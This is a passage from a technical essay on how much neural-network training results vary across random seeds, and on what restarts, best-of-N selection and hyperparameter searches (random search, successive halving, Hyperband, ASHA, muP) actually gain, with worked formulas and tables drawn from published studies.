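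The paper's MRPC example is mistaken. Average accuracy on this paraphrase task was 90.3%, yet the paper reports that two runs were both right on only 52% of questions. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must both be right on at least 80%. The WiC result is a safer example, since its runs had fairly similar accuracy but disagreed on about a fifth of the questions.

Outliers also occur when people fine-tune much larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. After weeks of comparing datasets and recipes, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap between the best and worst scores was larger than every data or recipe effect they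 had measured, which invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

The standard deviation across the three runs is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. One of the three runs failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%.

In the low-scoring run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line the prompt required, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so some of the drop may come from how the model presented its answers. Other behaviour hardly differed between the runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words.

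### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a reputation for depending heavily on the seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves were far enough apart to look like they came from different algorithms. Such differences arise partly because an agent learns from the results of its own actions, so a small early difference changes the data it learns from later.

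Language models trained by reinforcement learning usually vary less between seeds. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

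Several papers each report three runs with different seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) are about maths, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) is about programming, and *WinDOM* (2026) is about locating items on a computer screen. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) is about agents that reason while information is still arriving.

| Source | What it measures | Spread over three runs |
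|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Average of six maths tests | Standard deviation of 0.46 points (1.5-billion-parameter model) and 0.44 (7-billion) |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Average of six maths tests | Scores of 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Hard programming problems | Standard deviation below 0.5 points (32-billion) and about 0.7 to 1.0 (7-billion) |
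| *WinDOM* | Three screen-location tests | Best and worst run 0.4 to 0.9 points apart |
| *Never Stop Thinking* | Three agent tests | Standard deviations of 5, 6 and 12 points |

The shared starting point probably explains much of the similarity. In *WinDOM*, all three runs started from the same checkpoint, which the developers had already fine-tuned for the task. When they applied GRPO to a base model without this fine-tuning, its accuracy never rose above 30%.

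The starting checkpoint may affect the spread between runs as well as their average. In *PRIOR* (2026), the same reinforcement-learning recipe gave a standard deviation of 1.08 points from one checkpoint and 0.19 from another. With three runs from each checkpoint, chance alone would produce a ratio at least that large about 6% of the time.

Averaging over several tests also makes the runs look more alike. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, three GRPO runs with nearly equal averages scored 26.5%, 24.2% and 24.6% on AIME 2024, a maths competition with only 30 problems. *SD-Search* (2026) trains search agents from five seeds and reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with thousands of questions, and 2.2 to 2.8 points, or about three questions, on a test with 125.

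*SD-Search* also states that fine-tuning on worked examples generally varies less between seeds than reinforcement learning does. Its own evidence is one fine-tuned method whose results varied slightly less than those of two reinforcement-learning methods. But the Greek fine-tuning runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, varied more than most of the reinforcement-learning runs in the table.

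Some of the apparent variation comes from measurement. Developers often want to know which training questions a model cannot learn to solve, and different seeds seem to give different lists. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares two such lists by the number of questions on both divided by the number on either. This overlap was 0.751 for models trained from different seeds. For one model tested twice with fresh samples of its answers, it was only 0.798. Testing the same model again therefore produced about 81% of the disagreement seen between seeds. (Keller Jordan has made a related argument about image classifiers, which limits how much anyone can gain by picking the best seed.)

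A run's rank can also depend on the measure. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares three GRPO runs on AIME problems by their success rate on a single attempt and by the share of problems they solve at least once in 256 attempts. The run with seed 42 was the worst of the three on single attempts, at 7.6%, and the best with 256 attempts, at 47.8%.

Longer training doesn't necessarily remove the variation. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit a curve to each run's progress to estimate the success rate at which it would level off. Three independent runs of their best recipe put this ceiling at about 0.61, with a margin of ±0.02. Increasing the numerical precision of one layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far outside that margin.

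Runs that differ only in their seed can also fail together. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which an older copy of the model writes the answers, and the system refreshes that copy every S updates. Some runs improved for a while and then lost most of their reward. To avoid this collapse, S multiplied by the learning rate had to stay below a roughly constant limit. Three runs of an unstable setting, each with a different seed, all collapsed in the same batch. A new seed would not have rescued them; they needed a lower learning rate or more frequent refreshes. In *PolyPythias*, by contrast, most seeds avoided the failure that hit two of the 410-million-parameter runs.

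### Behaviour outside the training distribution

Runs with similar scores can behave very differently on inputs unlike their training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Only the data order and the starting weights of the output layer varied. On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

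The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on the items that test whether a model recognizes that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

Relying on shared words works for most of MNLI, so a network that does this can score as well as one that uses grammar. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so a shared starting point doesn't guarantee that runs will generalize alike.

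D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy was almost identical on ordinary photographs but varied far more on pixelated ones. They found a similar problem when models that detect eye disease were tested on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. In principle, such hidden differences could extend to the models' goals.

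Underspecification can also affect ordinary inputs, in properties that the training signal doesn't constrain. *QLPO* (2026) reports three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 68.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Response length averaged 9,256 with a standard deviation of 1,076, so relative to its average, length varied about sixteen times as much as accuracy. In the Greek fine-tuning runs, by contrast, length was fairly stable while accuracy moved by several points. This is probably because those models learned to imitate written examples of particular lengths, whereas the usual GRPO reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on its length.

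Runs that differ only in their seed can differ in whether they have a capability at all. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on artificial tasks such as counting, then tested them on longer sequences than any in training. At some model sizes the runs split into two groups, one that learned a rule that extended to longer sequences and one that did not. The share of runs in each group changed gradually with model size. If researchers train only one network of each size, this gradual change can look like a sudden jump in ability. The average across seeds can also mislead, because it may be a score that hardly any run gets.

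### When one run can stand in for another

Runs of a stable recipe are nearly interchangeable if all that matters is the average score on a large test that resembles the training data. This is usually true of pretraining small language models, and of much of the reinforcement learning that starts from a shared checkpoint. Most seeds reach a low loss in these settings, so a developer who trains only once takes a small risk.

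Runs differ more from seed to seed when the training recipe is close to failing, as it is in some fine-tuning on small datasets. Runs that fail outright usually have clearly worse validation scores, so even a crude filter can remove them.

Differences in how networks generalize are harder to select on. McCoy's team could have picked the model with the best MNLI score and still learned nothing useful about how it would do on HANS. To choose between such runs, developers need a test of the behaviour they care about, so they must know in advance what to look for.

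## How much is gained by keeping the best of many runs?

Keeping the best of N runs can help in two ways. If some runs fail, extra runs make it more likely that at least one works. If every run works, the best may still be better than the average, though often by much less than the scores suggest.

### The chance that at least one run succeeds

Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N runs then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

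P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.3, ten runs give a 97% chance of at least one success, and thirteen give 99%.

Under Flint's definition, keeping the best of many runs can be described as giving the set of runs a larger basin of attraction, though each run's own basin stays the same size. A run with p = 0.3 reaches its target from 30% of random starts. Ten such runs, taken as one system, miss the target only if all ten start outside the single-run basin, which is true of fewer than 3% of possible sets of ten starts.

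A larger network can have a similar effect within a single run. Frankle and Carbin's two-unit XOR network reaches zero loss in 17.6% of runs, so by the formula it needs fourteen runs to have at least as good a chance of doing so as one run of the ten-unit network. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) studies this trade-off in about 200,000 training runs, using networks with 10 to 100,000 hidden units. The task was sparse parity, in which the network must work out whether an odd number of 1s appears among a few relevant bits hidden in a longer string. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed less data. The paper's explanation, which is close to Frankle and Carbin's, is that a wider network contains more subnetworks that might have lucky starting weights.

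Restarts also require a test that identifies successful runs. Someone who trains ten networks and picks one at random gets a working network 30% of the time, the same as with one run.

An imperfect test puts a ceiling on the gain. Suppose a developer keeps training until a run passes, and the test passes every good run but also a fraction f of the bad ones. The chance that the accepted run is good is

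p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If 30% of runs are good (p = 0.3) and the test passes every good run but also 10% of bad ones (f = 0.1), a run that passes has an 81% chance of being good. More restarts won't raise that chance. If only 1% of runs are good, the same test gives 9%, so rare successes need a much more accurate test. The failed BERT runs were easy to detect because they scored close to random guessing.

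### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, an early machine that relied on restarts. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the current from each unit pushed on the other units' magnets. Depending on the strength and direction of these connections, the magnets either settled in the centre, returning there if pushed, or swung away faster and faster.

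Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, and Ashby had copied the connection values for these positions from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved the switch to its next position, and the switch kept moving until the magnet stayed within the limit. The four switches together allowed 390,625 combinations.

In one test, Ashby used a single unit that fed back into itself. He reversed the connection, so that the feedback pushed the magnet further out instead of back. The magnet swung out, the switch moved once, and the new value happened to restore stability. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three unstable values before the fourth worked.

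Ashby compared the homeostat with an autopilot. An autopilot levels a plane after each gust, but one connected to the wing flaps in reverse makes every roll worse. A homeostat in its place would change its settings until it found some that levelled the plane.

The magnets' feedback corresponds to the inner loop and the switches to the outer loop. In Flint's terms, a reversed connection is damage to the engine. The homeostat could recover from it because its outer loop replaced the engine's settings. It kept the first setting that passed its test, even if a better one existed. If no combination had been stable, it would have kept switching forever.

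### How much better is the best run?

When all the runs work, the gain depends on how much their scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of ten runs is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The table gives this expected gain for larger numbers of runs and applies it to the pretraining runs of Kim and colleagues, whose final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0082.

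| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations from the mean | Bits of selection, at most | Expected reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 0.027 |

Each row takes ten times as much compute as the one before and adds a smaller gain. Even keeping the best of a thousand runs gains less than a third of the 0.09 that the team expects from doubling the model's size.

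The column of bits measures how far selection can narrow down the outcome, where one bit halves the possibilities. Best-of-N selection supplies at most log₂(N) bits. This is because the chosen run is one of the N, so selection can make any kind of outcome at most N times as likely as it is in a single run. If one run in a million produces a network with some unusual property, choosing from a thousand runs will find such a network at most one time in a thousand, however good the test is. (This limit applies to a single round of selection. Repeated rounds during training can add up to more.)

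Averaging the runs' outputs is an alternative to picking one. Kim and colleagues found that varying only the initial weights or only the data order gives most of the benefit of averaging, with data order helping slightly more. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) measures how the benefit grows with the number of networks. The gap between the loss of E averaged networks and that of an infinitely large ensemble shrinks roughly as 1/E, so ten networks close about 90% of the gap that a single network leaves. But all ten have to run every time someone uses the model, whereas selection leaves only one.

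### Selection on noisy scores

In practice, a run's score is its quality plus noise, which we have ignored so far. Picking the highest score favours runs whose noise raised their score.

Let r be the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the expected quality of a run with score s is

μ + r(s − μ)

where μ is the average score. So if a quarter of the variance is real, a quarter of the apparent gain is real. The best of 100 runs will look 2.5 standard deviations better than average, but on new test data its expected lead is only about 0.6.

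More runs increase the real and illusory parts of the gain in the same proportion. To increase r, developers need a better measurement, such as a larger test set. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's scores over its last few checkpoints before comparing seeds, which removes some of the fluctuation between checkpoints.

For pretraining loss, r is close to 1. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model from five seeds and tested each on 204,800 validation sequences. The losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027, and subtracting the estimated error from using a finite validation set left 0.00267. The real share of the spread may be even higher, because all five models were tested on the same sequences. An unusually hard sample would have raised all their losses together and left the ranking much the same.

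A developer can quite reliably identify the run with the lowest loss, but gains little by doing so. Benchmark scores vary more between runs. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model gave very different accuracies on many benchmarks, even when the data order was fixed. Perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, stayed relatively stable. According to the paper, perplexity alone is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Selecting on benchmarks might therefore gain more, but only if the differences between runs are real rather than noise.

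Differences in score between runs are sometimes larger than a benchmark's sampling error. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of their 1,000-question Greek benchmark at ±3.4 points and found that the variation between their fine-tuning runs was roughly twice as large. Rejecting their one low-scoring run would therefore have been a real improvement.

### Are some seeds lucky?

To find out how much of the variation between image classifiers is real, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. With the longest training, 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points.

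Jordan then split the test images into two halves, ranked the runs by accuracy on the first half, and measured their accuracy on the second. The top quarter of runs were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half, and the best run was no better than average.

A newly trained network has some probability of misclassifying each test image, and its errors on different images are almost independent. In one example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. A high-scoring run is therefore mostly one that happened to be right on more of the uncertain images in that particular test set.

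If errors are fully independent, the variance of the test score is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the longest training, and Jordan measured 0.149. He used the small excess over the prediction to estimate how much runs would differ on an unlimited supply of new images, and arrived at 0.033 points.

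That makes r about 5%. Choosing the best of a thousand such runs would appear to gain about 0.48 points, but the real gain would be about 0.02, or one more correct image in roughly 4,000.

Jordan does not conclude that selection never works. Choosing among seeds gained almost nothing in standard image training, but the real share was much larger when he stopped training early, and when he fine-tuned the large version of BERT on the paraphrase task MRPC:

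| Training | Standard deviation on the test set, in points | Estimated real standard deviation | Real share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5% |
| BERT-base on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

The BERT results come from 1,000 runs of each version. For BERT-base, the top 15% of seeds on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set, so picking the best seed would mostly have selected for noise. The gain is real for BERT-large, which supports Phang and colleagues' practice of restarting it twenty times.

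Real differences between seeds also appear when the test images differ from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated a real standard deviation between them of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs, but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Choosing among seeds by their scores on sketches could therefore bring a real gain.

The learning rate also affects how much runs really differ. On CIFAR-10, raising it from the best value, 0.5, to 1.0 increased the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimates that it multiplied the real variance by five. He conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that does not cause significant real variance between runs. If he is right, developers who have already tuned the learning rate will gain little by picking the best seed.

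Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He trained a similar small network on CIFAR-10 from 10,000 seeds, each for 30 seconds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. When he trained 500 networks for twice as long, the standard deviation only fell to 0.20. Because the spread stayed stable after the networks had converged, he concluded that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others".

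Picard's measurements are compatible with Jordan's, but his conclusion does not follow from them. A stable spread of scores doesn't show that the same seeds would score highest on new images, and he did not check whether they would. His lowest and highest scores are also close to what we would expect among 10,000 draws from a bell curve with his mean and standard deviation, which is about 89.1% and 90.9%.

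Test-set noise could also account for most of the spread in Picard's longer runs, which made more errors than Jordan's. If noise variance rises in proportion to the error rate, as Jordan proves for well-calibrated two-class problems, noise alone should give Picard's longer runs a standard deviation of about 0.19, close to the measured 0.20. This estimate is rough because CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Test-set noise may also explain why longer training did not remove the variation, since this noise depends on the number of test images and on how many of them the networks classify with low confidence.

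Picard warns that a half-point improvement in a published paper may come from the seed alone. That warning is still sound, and Jordan's result strengthens it. Every small change to a model also changes its random path through training, so researchers who keep the changes that score better are selecting seeds without knowing it. Picard thinks competition between papers for publication has a similar effect across the field.

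Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that developers should optimise the seed like any other hyperparameter. His examples are large pretrained language models such as BERT, and Jordan's measurements support him for BERT-large on a small dataset. In standard image training, following the same advice would waste nearly all the extra runs. Seeds also differ from learning rates because the result from one seed doesn't help predict the results from nearby seeds. If a learning rate of 0.001 works well, 0.0011 probably will too, but a good result from seed 3407 doesn't make a good result from 3408 any more likely.

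### When to abandon a run and start again

Computer scientists worked out the theory of restarts for algorithms that always find a correct answer but take a random amount of time. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues studied programs that solve puzzles by filling in one value at a time and backing up when they reach a contradiction. One puzzle was to complete a partly filled grid so that every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column.

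Of 10,000 runs of a randomised solver on a single grid, half finished after backing up at most once, but 0.5% were still going after backing up 100,000 times. A bad choice near the start can send the solver into a huge set of possibilities that contains no solution, and it may search all of them before it reconsiders that choice.

Run times like these have a heavy tail. The chance that a run takes longer than x falls only as a power of x:

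P(X > x) ≈ Cx^(−α), with 0 < α < 2

If α is 1 or less, the average run time is infinite, even though most runs are quick. Restarts remove the tail of very long runs. On a larger grid, with a limit of 300 backtracks in total, the solver failed about 70% of the time without restarts and about 0.01% of the time when it restarted after every 4 backtracks. The reliability formula fits this well, because 300 backtracks allow 75 short attempts, and a 12% chance of success on each is enough to make failure that rare.

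The time needed to find a solution depends on the cutoff, the length at which an unsuccessful attempt is abandoned. If attempts of length t succeed with probability F(t), finding a solution takes about t/F(t) steps when most attempts reach the cutoff. On a planning problem about moving packages, Gomes and colleagues found that a cutoff of 16 backtracks worked best. Only 0.9% of attempts succeeded, but finding a solution took an average of 1,861 backtracks in total. With a cutoff of 250, twice as many attempts succeeded, but the average rose to 13,456 backtracks. With a cutoff of 2, no attempt succeeded.

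Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) proved that if we know the distribution of run times, the best strategy is to restart after the same fixed cutoff every time. If we don't know it, they recommend runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling the length whenever two runs of a given length have finished. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies the idea to robot motion planning, states that if the best possible strategy takes an expected time T, this one takes at most on the order of T log T, and no strategy without knowledge of the distribution can do better in the worst case. Gomes and colleagues found that in practice the schedule often took too long to reach useful run lengths.

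Restarts help when a run that has already taken a long time is likely to need more time to finish than a fresh one. Wörz and Lorenz prove that restarts help algorithms with long-tailed run times. Without such a tail, restarts save little time. Gomes and colleagues found no sign of a heavy tail on a block-stacking problem, and restarts cut its solving time only from 30 minutes to 23. On the package problem, restarts cut the solving time from 108 minutes to 95 seconds.

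A neural network run normally has a fixed length, but the same reasoning applies to runs that get stuck. Suppose a failing run becomes recognisable after a fraction c of its planned length, and the developer stops it there and tries another seed. The expected cost of one success, counted in full-length runs, is

1 + c(1 − p)/p

If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.3, restarting until one succeeds takes the compute of 3.3 full runs on average when failures show only at the end, and 1.2 when they show after a tenth of the training. In the GPT-2 measurement, about one run in ten diverged within the first 5% of training, so restarting would add less than 1% to the expected compute.

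Some failures are hard to detect early. In the PolyPythias pretraining runs, the warning signs in the weights became reliable only late in training. Stopping runs too readily also discards some that would have recovered.

### When every run has the same flaw

All of these gains depend on the runs failing independently. Suppose a developer estimates from experience that a new recipe has a 30% chance of working. If success depends only on the seed, at least one of ten runs will succeed 97% of the time. If it depends only on the recipe, so that 30% of such recipes work from every seed and the rest from none, the chance that any of the ten runs succeeds is still 30%.

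We often can't tell from a few failed runs which situation we are in. If three runs out of three fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The timing of the failures can be more informative. All three of Song and colleagues' unstable runs collapsed in the same batch, which would be unlikely if each had failed through separate bad luck.

A shared flaw is harder to notice when it doesn't lower the score. If every run learns the same shortcut and the validation data contains it too, all the runs will pass, and the highest-scoring run may be the one that uses the shortcut best. More seeds cannot correct this, so the developer has to change the data, the test or the training settings.

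## What does a hyperparameter search correct that gradient descent does not?

When every seed fails in the same way, as Song and colleagues' unstable runs did, the developer has to change the training settings. The usual method is a hyperparameter search (or sweep), which keeps the settings whose network scores best on held-out data. Like restarting from new seeds, a search gives training more attempts. A low loss on the training examples is not quite what the developer wants, and a search can also correct for that difference, which no number of restarts would do.

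### Why gradient steps cannot choose their own settings

A gradient step can only adjust quantities that the loss depends on. The learning rate does not appear in the loss L(θ), so the gradient has no entry for it. The number of layers does affect the loss, but it is a whole number, so the loss has no derivative with respect to it.

Weight decay is a more instructive case, because gradient descent could adjust it and would get it wrong. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, which makes it harder for a network to fit accidents of its training examples. In the simplest version, training minimizes

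L(θ) + ½λ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the decay. Suppose we treated λ as one more weight. The slope of this expression with respect to λ is ½‖θ‖², which is never negative, so gradient steps would keep lowering λ until the penalty was gone.

Judging each λ by the training loss alone, without the penalty, gives the same answer. Let θ₁ be the best weights for a small λ₁, and θ₂ the best weights for a larger λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other under its own λ:

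L(θ₁) + ½λ₁‖θ₁‖² ≤ L(θ₂) + ½λ₁‖θ₂‖²

L(θ₂) + ½λ₂‖θ₂‖² ≤ L(θ₁) + ½λ₂‖θ₁‖²

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves ‖θ₂‖² ≤ ‖θ₁‖². Putting that back into the first line gives L(θ₁) ≤ L(θ₂). More weight decay therefore never lowers the training loss at the minimum.

A model with a single weight w shows why some weight decay can still be useful. Suppose the best value of w is 1.2 on a small, noisy training set and 1.0 on a large held-out set. The training loss is ½(w − 1.2)² and the held-out loss is ½(w − 1)². Training with weight decay of strength λ settles at w = 1.2/(1 + λ).

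| λ | Final weight | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.059 | 0.010 |

Only the held-out column shows that 0.2 is the best of these values.

The proof assumes that training reaches the minimum on a fixed set of examples. Language model pretraining often uses each piece of text only once, so the training loss is close to a held-out score, and weight decay can lower that loss by changing the course of training.

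*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) describes the choice of hyperparameters as an "outer-loop optimization problem". If A_h is a complete training run with hyperparameters h, and V is the loss on the validation set, the task is to find the h that minimizes V(A_h(training data)), which is a different function from the one that training minimizes.

Choosing among seeds by validation score also uses V, but every run still descends the same training loss. Changing λ moves the minimum, from 1.2 to 1.0 in the example. In Flint's terms, the search retargets the inner loop with information from examples that the gradient steps never use.

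### Grid search and random search

In a grid search, the developer picks a few values for each hyperparameter and trains a network for every combination. Four values for each of seven hyperparameters would require 16,384 runs. Many of these runs are wasted when only a few hyperparameters matter. If a three-by-three grid varies the learning rate and a second setting that has no effect, its nine runs test only three learning rates, while nine random draws would test nine different ones.

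Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with grid search on eight image-classification tasks, using small networks with seven hyperparameters. Eight random trials matched or beat an earlier study's grid searches, which averaged 100 runs each. Between one and four hyperparameters mattered on each task. The learning rate always did, but the others varied by task, so no small grid could have suited all eight tasks.

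The range of the search also matters. When Bergstra and Bengio added several ways of preprocessing the images, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, because many of the new options made the networks worse. With 64 trials or more, it found better networks than it had in the smaller range. Expert guidance can still help. On a harder problem with 32 hyperparameters, random search beat a researcher's combination of manual and grid search on one dataset, matched it on four and did worse on two.

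A simple calculation shows how many random draws are enough. Each draw has a 5% chance of landing in the best 5% of the settings in the range. The chance that at least one of 60 draws does so is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^60 ≈ 0.954

The formula is the same as for restarts, and it holds for any number of hyperparameters. Finding a setting in the best 1% with the same confidence takes 299 draws. But the "best 5%" means the best 5% of settings in the search range, so if every setting in that range is bad, the search can only be expected to find one of the least bad.

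### Successive halving, Hyperband and ASHA

Random search spends as much compute on hopeless settings as on good ones. Successive halving cuts the weak candidates early. With a reduction factor of 3, it trains every candidate briefly, keeps the best third, gives each survivor three times as much training, and repeats. Starting from 81 configurations, where a configuration is one value for every hyperparameter, it goes like this:

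| Round | Configurations | Training for each, in units | Total for the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, or 297 if survivors continue from checkpoints instead of starting again. Training all 81 configurations to the end would take 6,561 units. With 405 units, plain random search could complete only five full runs. The chance of including at least one of the best 5% of configurations is 23% with five samples and 98% with 81.

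The good configuration also has to survive every cut, and the first comes after 1/81 of the full training. Cutting this early could eliminate good values of weight decay, for example. A network that has barely started training has had little chance to overfit, so too little decay may score best at that point.

*Hyperband* (2016) deals with this by running successive halving several times with different starting points. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the formula for the number of starting configurations, which for a maximum of 81 units works out as follows:

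| Bracket | Starting configurations | Units of training before the first cut |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 1 |
| 3 | 34 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 27 |
| 0 | 5 | 81 (no cut) |

Bracket 0 is ordinary random search. It uses about a fifth of the total compute, so even if early scores are worthless, Hyperband should need only about five times as much compute as random search to do equally well. *DEHB* (2021) states more generally that Hyperband is slower than random search by at most a constant factor, and that it can fall behind other methods in long searches because it draws every candidate at random, without using earlier results to guide the choice.

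Successive halving also leaves machines idle while a few slow runs finish, because no candidate can advance until every run in its round is done (*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, 2024). *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) introduced an asynchronous version, ASHA, which promotes a candidate as soon as it ranks in the top third of those that have finished the round so far.

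This causes some wrong promotions, as *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) points out. If ASHA promotes the best of the first three finishers, there is about a 30% chance (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔) that none of the three belongs to the top third overall. A wrong promotion wastes some compute but does not remove better candidates, and ASHA often does much better than the synchronous version in practice.

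All these methods choose settings before a run starts, whereas population-based training can change them during it and so find a schedule.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Even five full training runs of the largest models would cost too much, so developers search on small models and transfer the result. However, the best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one.

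Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed the maximal update parametrization (muP) to keep the best learning rate stable as networks get wider. Each hidden unit sums n weighted inputs, and n grows with the network's width. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If these changes all push the sum in the same direction, it shifts in proportion to nη, so doubling the width doubles the effect of a step. Under muP, developers make the learning rate for these weights inversely proportional to width, and rescale the initial weights and the output layer to match. A learning rate of 0.004 at width 256 becomes 0.00025 at width 4,096.

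Larger models are not only wider but usually trained on more data. A second approach accounts for both changes by finding the best settings at several small scales, fitting a formula and extrapolating. *Predictable Scale* (2025) trained 120 language models with different learning rates and batch sizes to find where the loss was lowest. In its fitted formulas, the best batch size depends mainly on the amount of data, while the best learning rate depends on both the amount of data and the size of the model.

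*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) also found that the best batch size follows a power law in the amount of data, and it gives a rule for setting weight decay. In AdamW, the usual way of combining Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, so the influence of an old step fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps. The paper found that the best value of this fading time, as a fraction of the run, follows a power law in the number of training tokens per parameter, so a developer can calculate λ before starting a large run.

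Extrapolation can fail when a large model has a problem that smaller ones did not reveal. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from Yandex, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. At the learning rate that the scaling laws predicted, the signals inside its experts grew unstably, and the team had to add a term to the loss to control them. Data augmentation methods that had worked in short runs also needed substantial revision before they helped in full-scale pretraining.

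When settings that work for small models also work for large ones, a developer may train the large model only once, with the settings that did best in hundreds of smaller runs. A smooth final run is then stable partly because the developer had already ruled out settings that failed, as with the chemistry model MIST.

### How much compute goes into experiments

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the final runs that produced its released models took 9.6% of this. They made similar estimates for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public:

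| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These figures are uncertain. The OpenAI total comes from press reports about documents for investors, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over an unstated number of years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Assuming three years would make the total $6 billion and the final runs about 8% of it.

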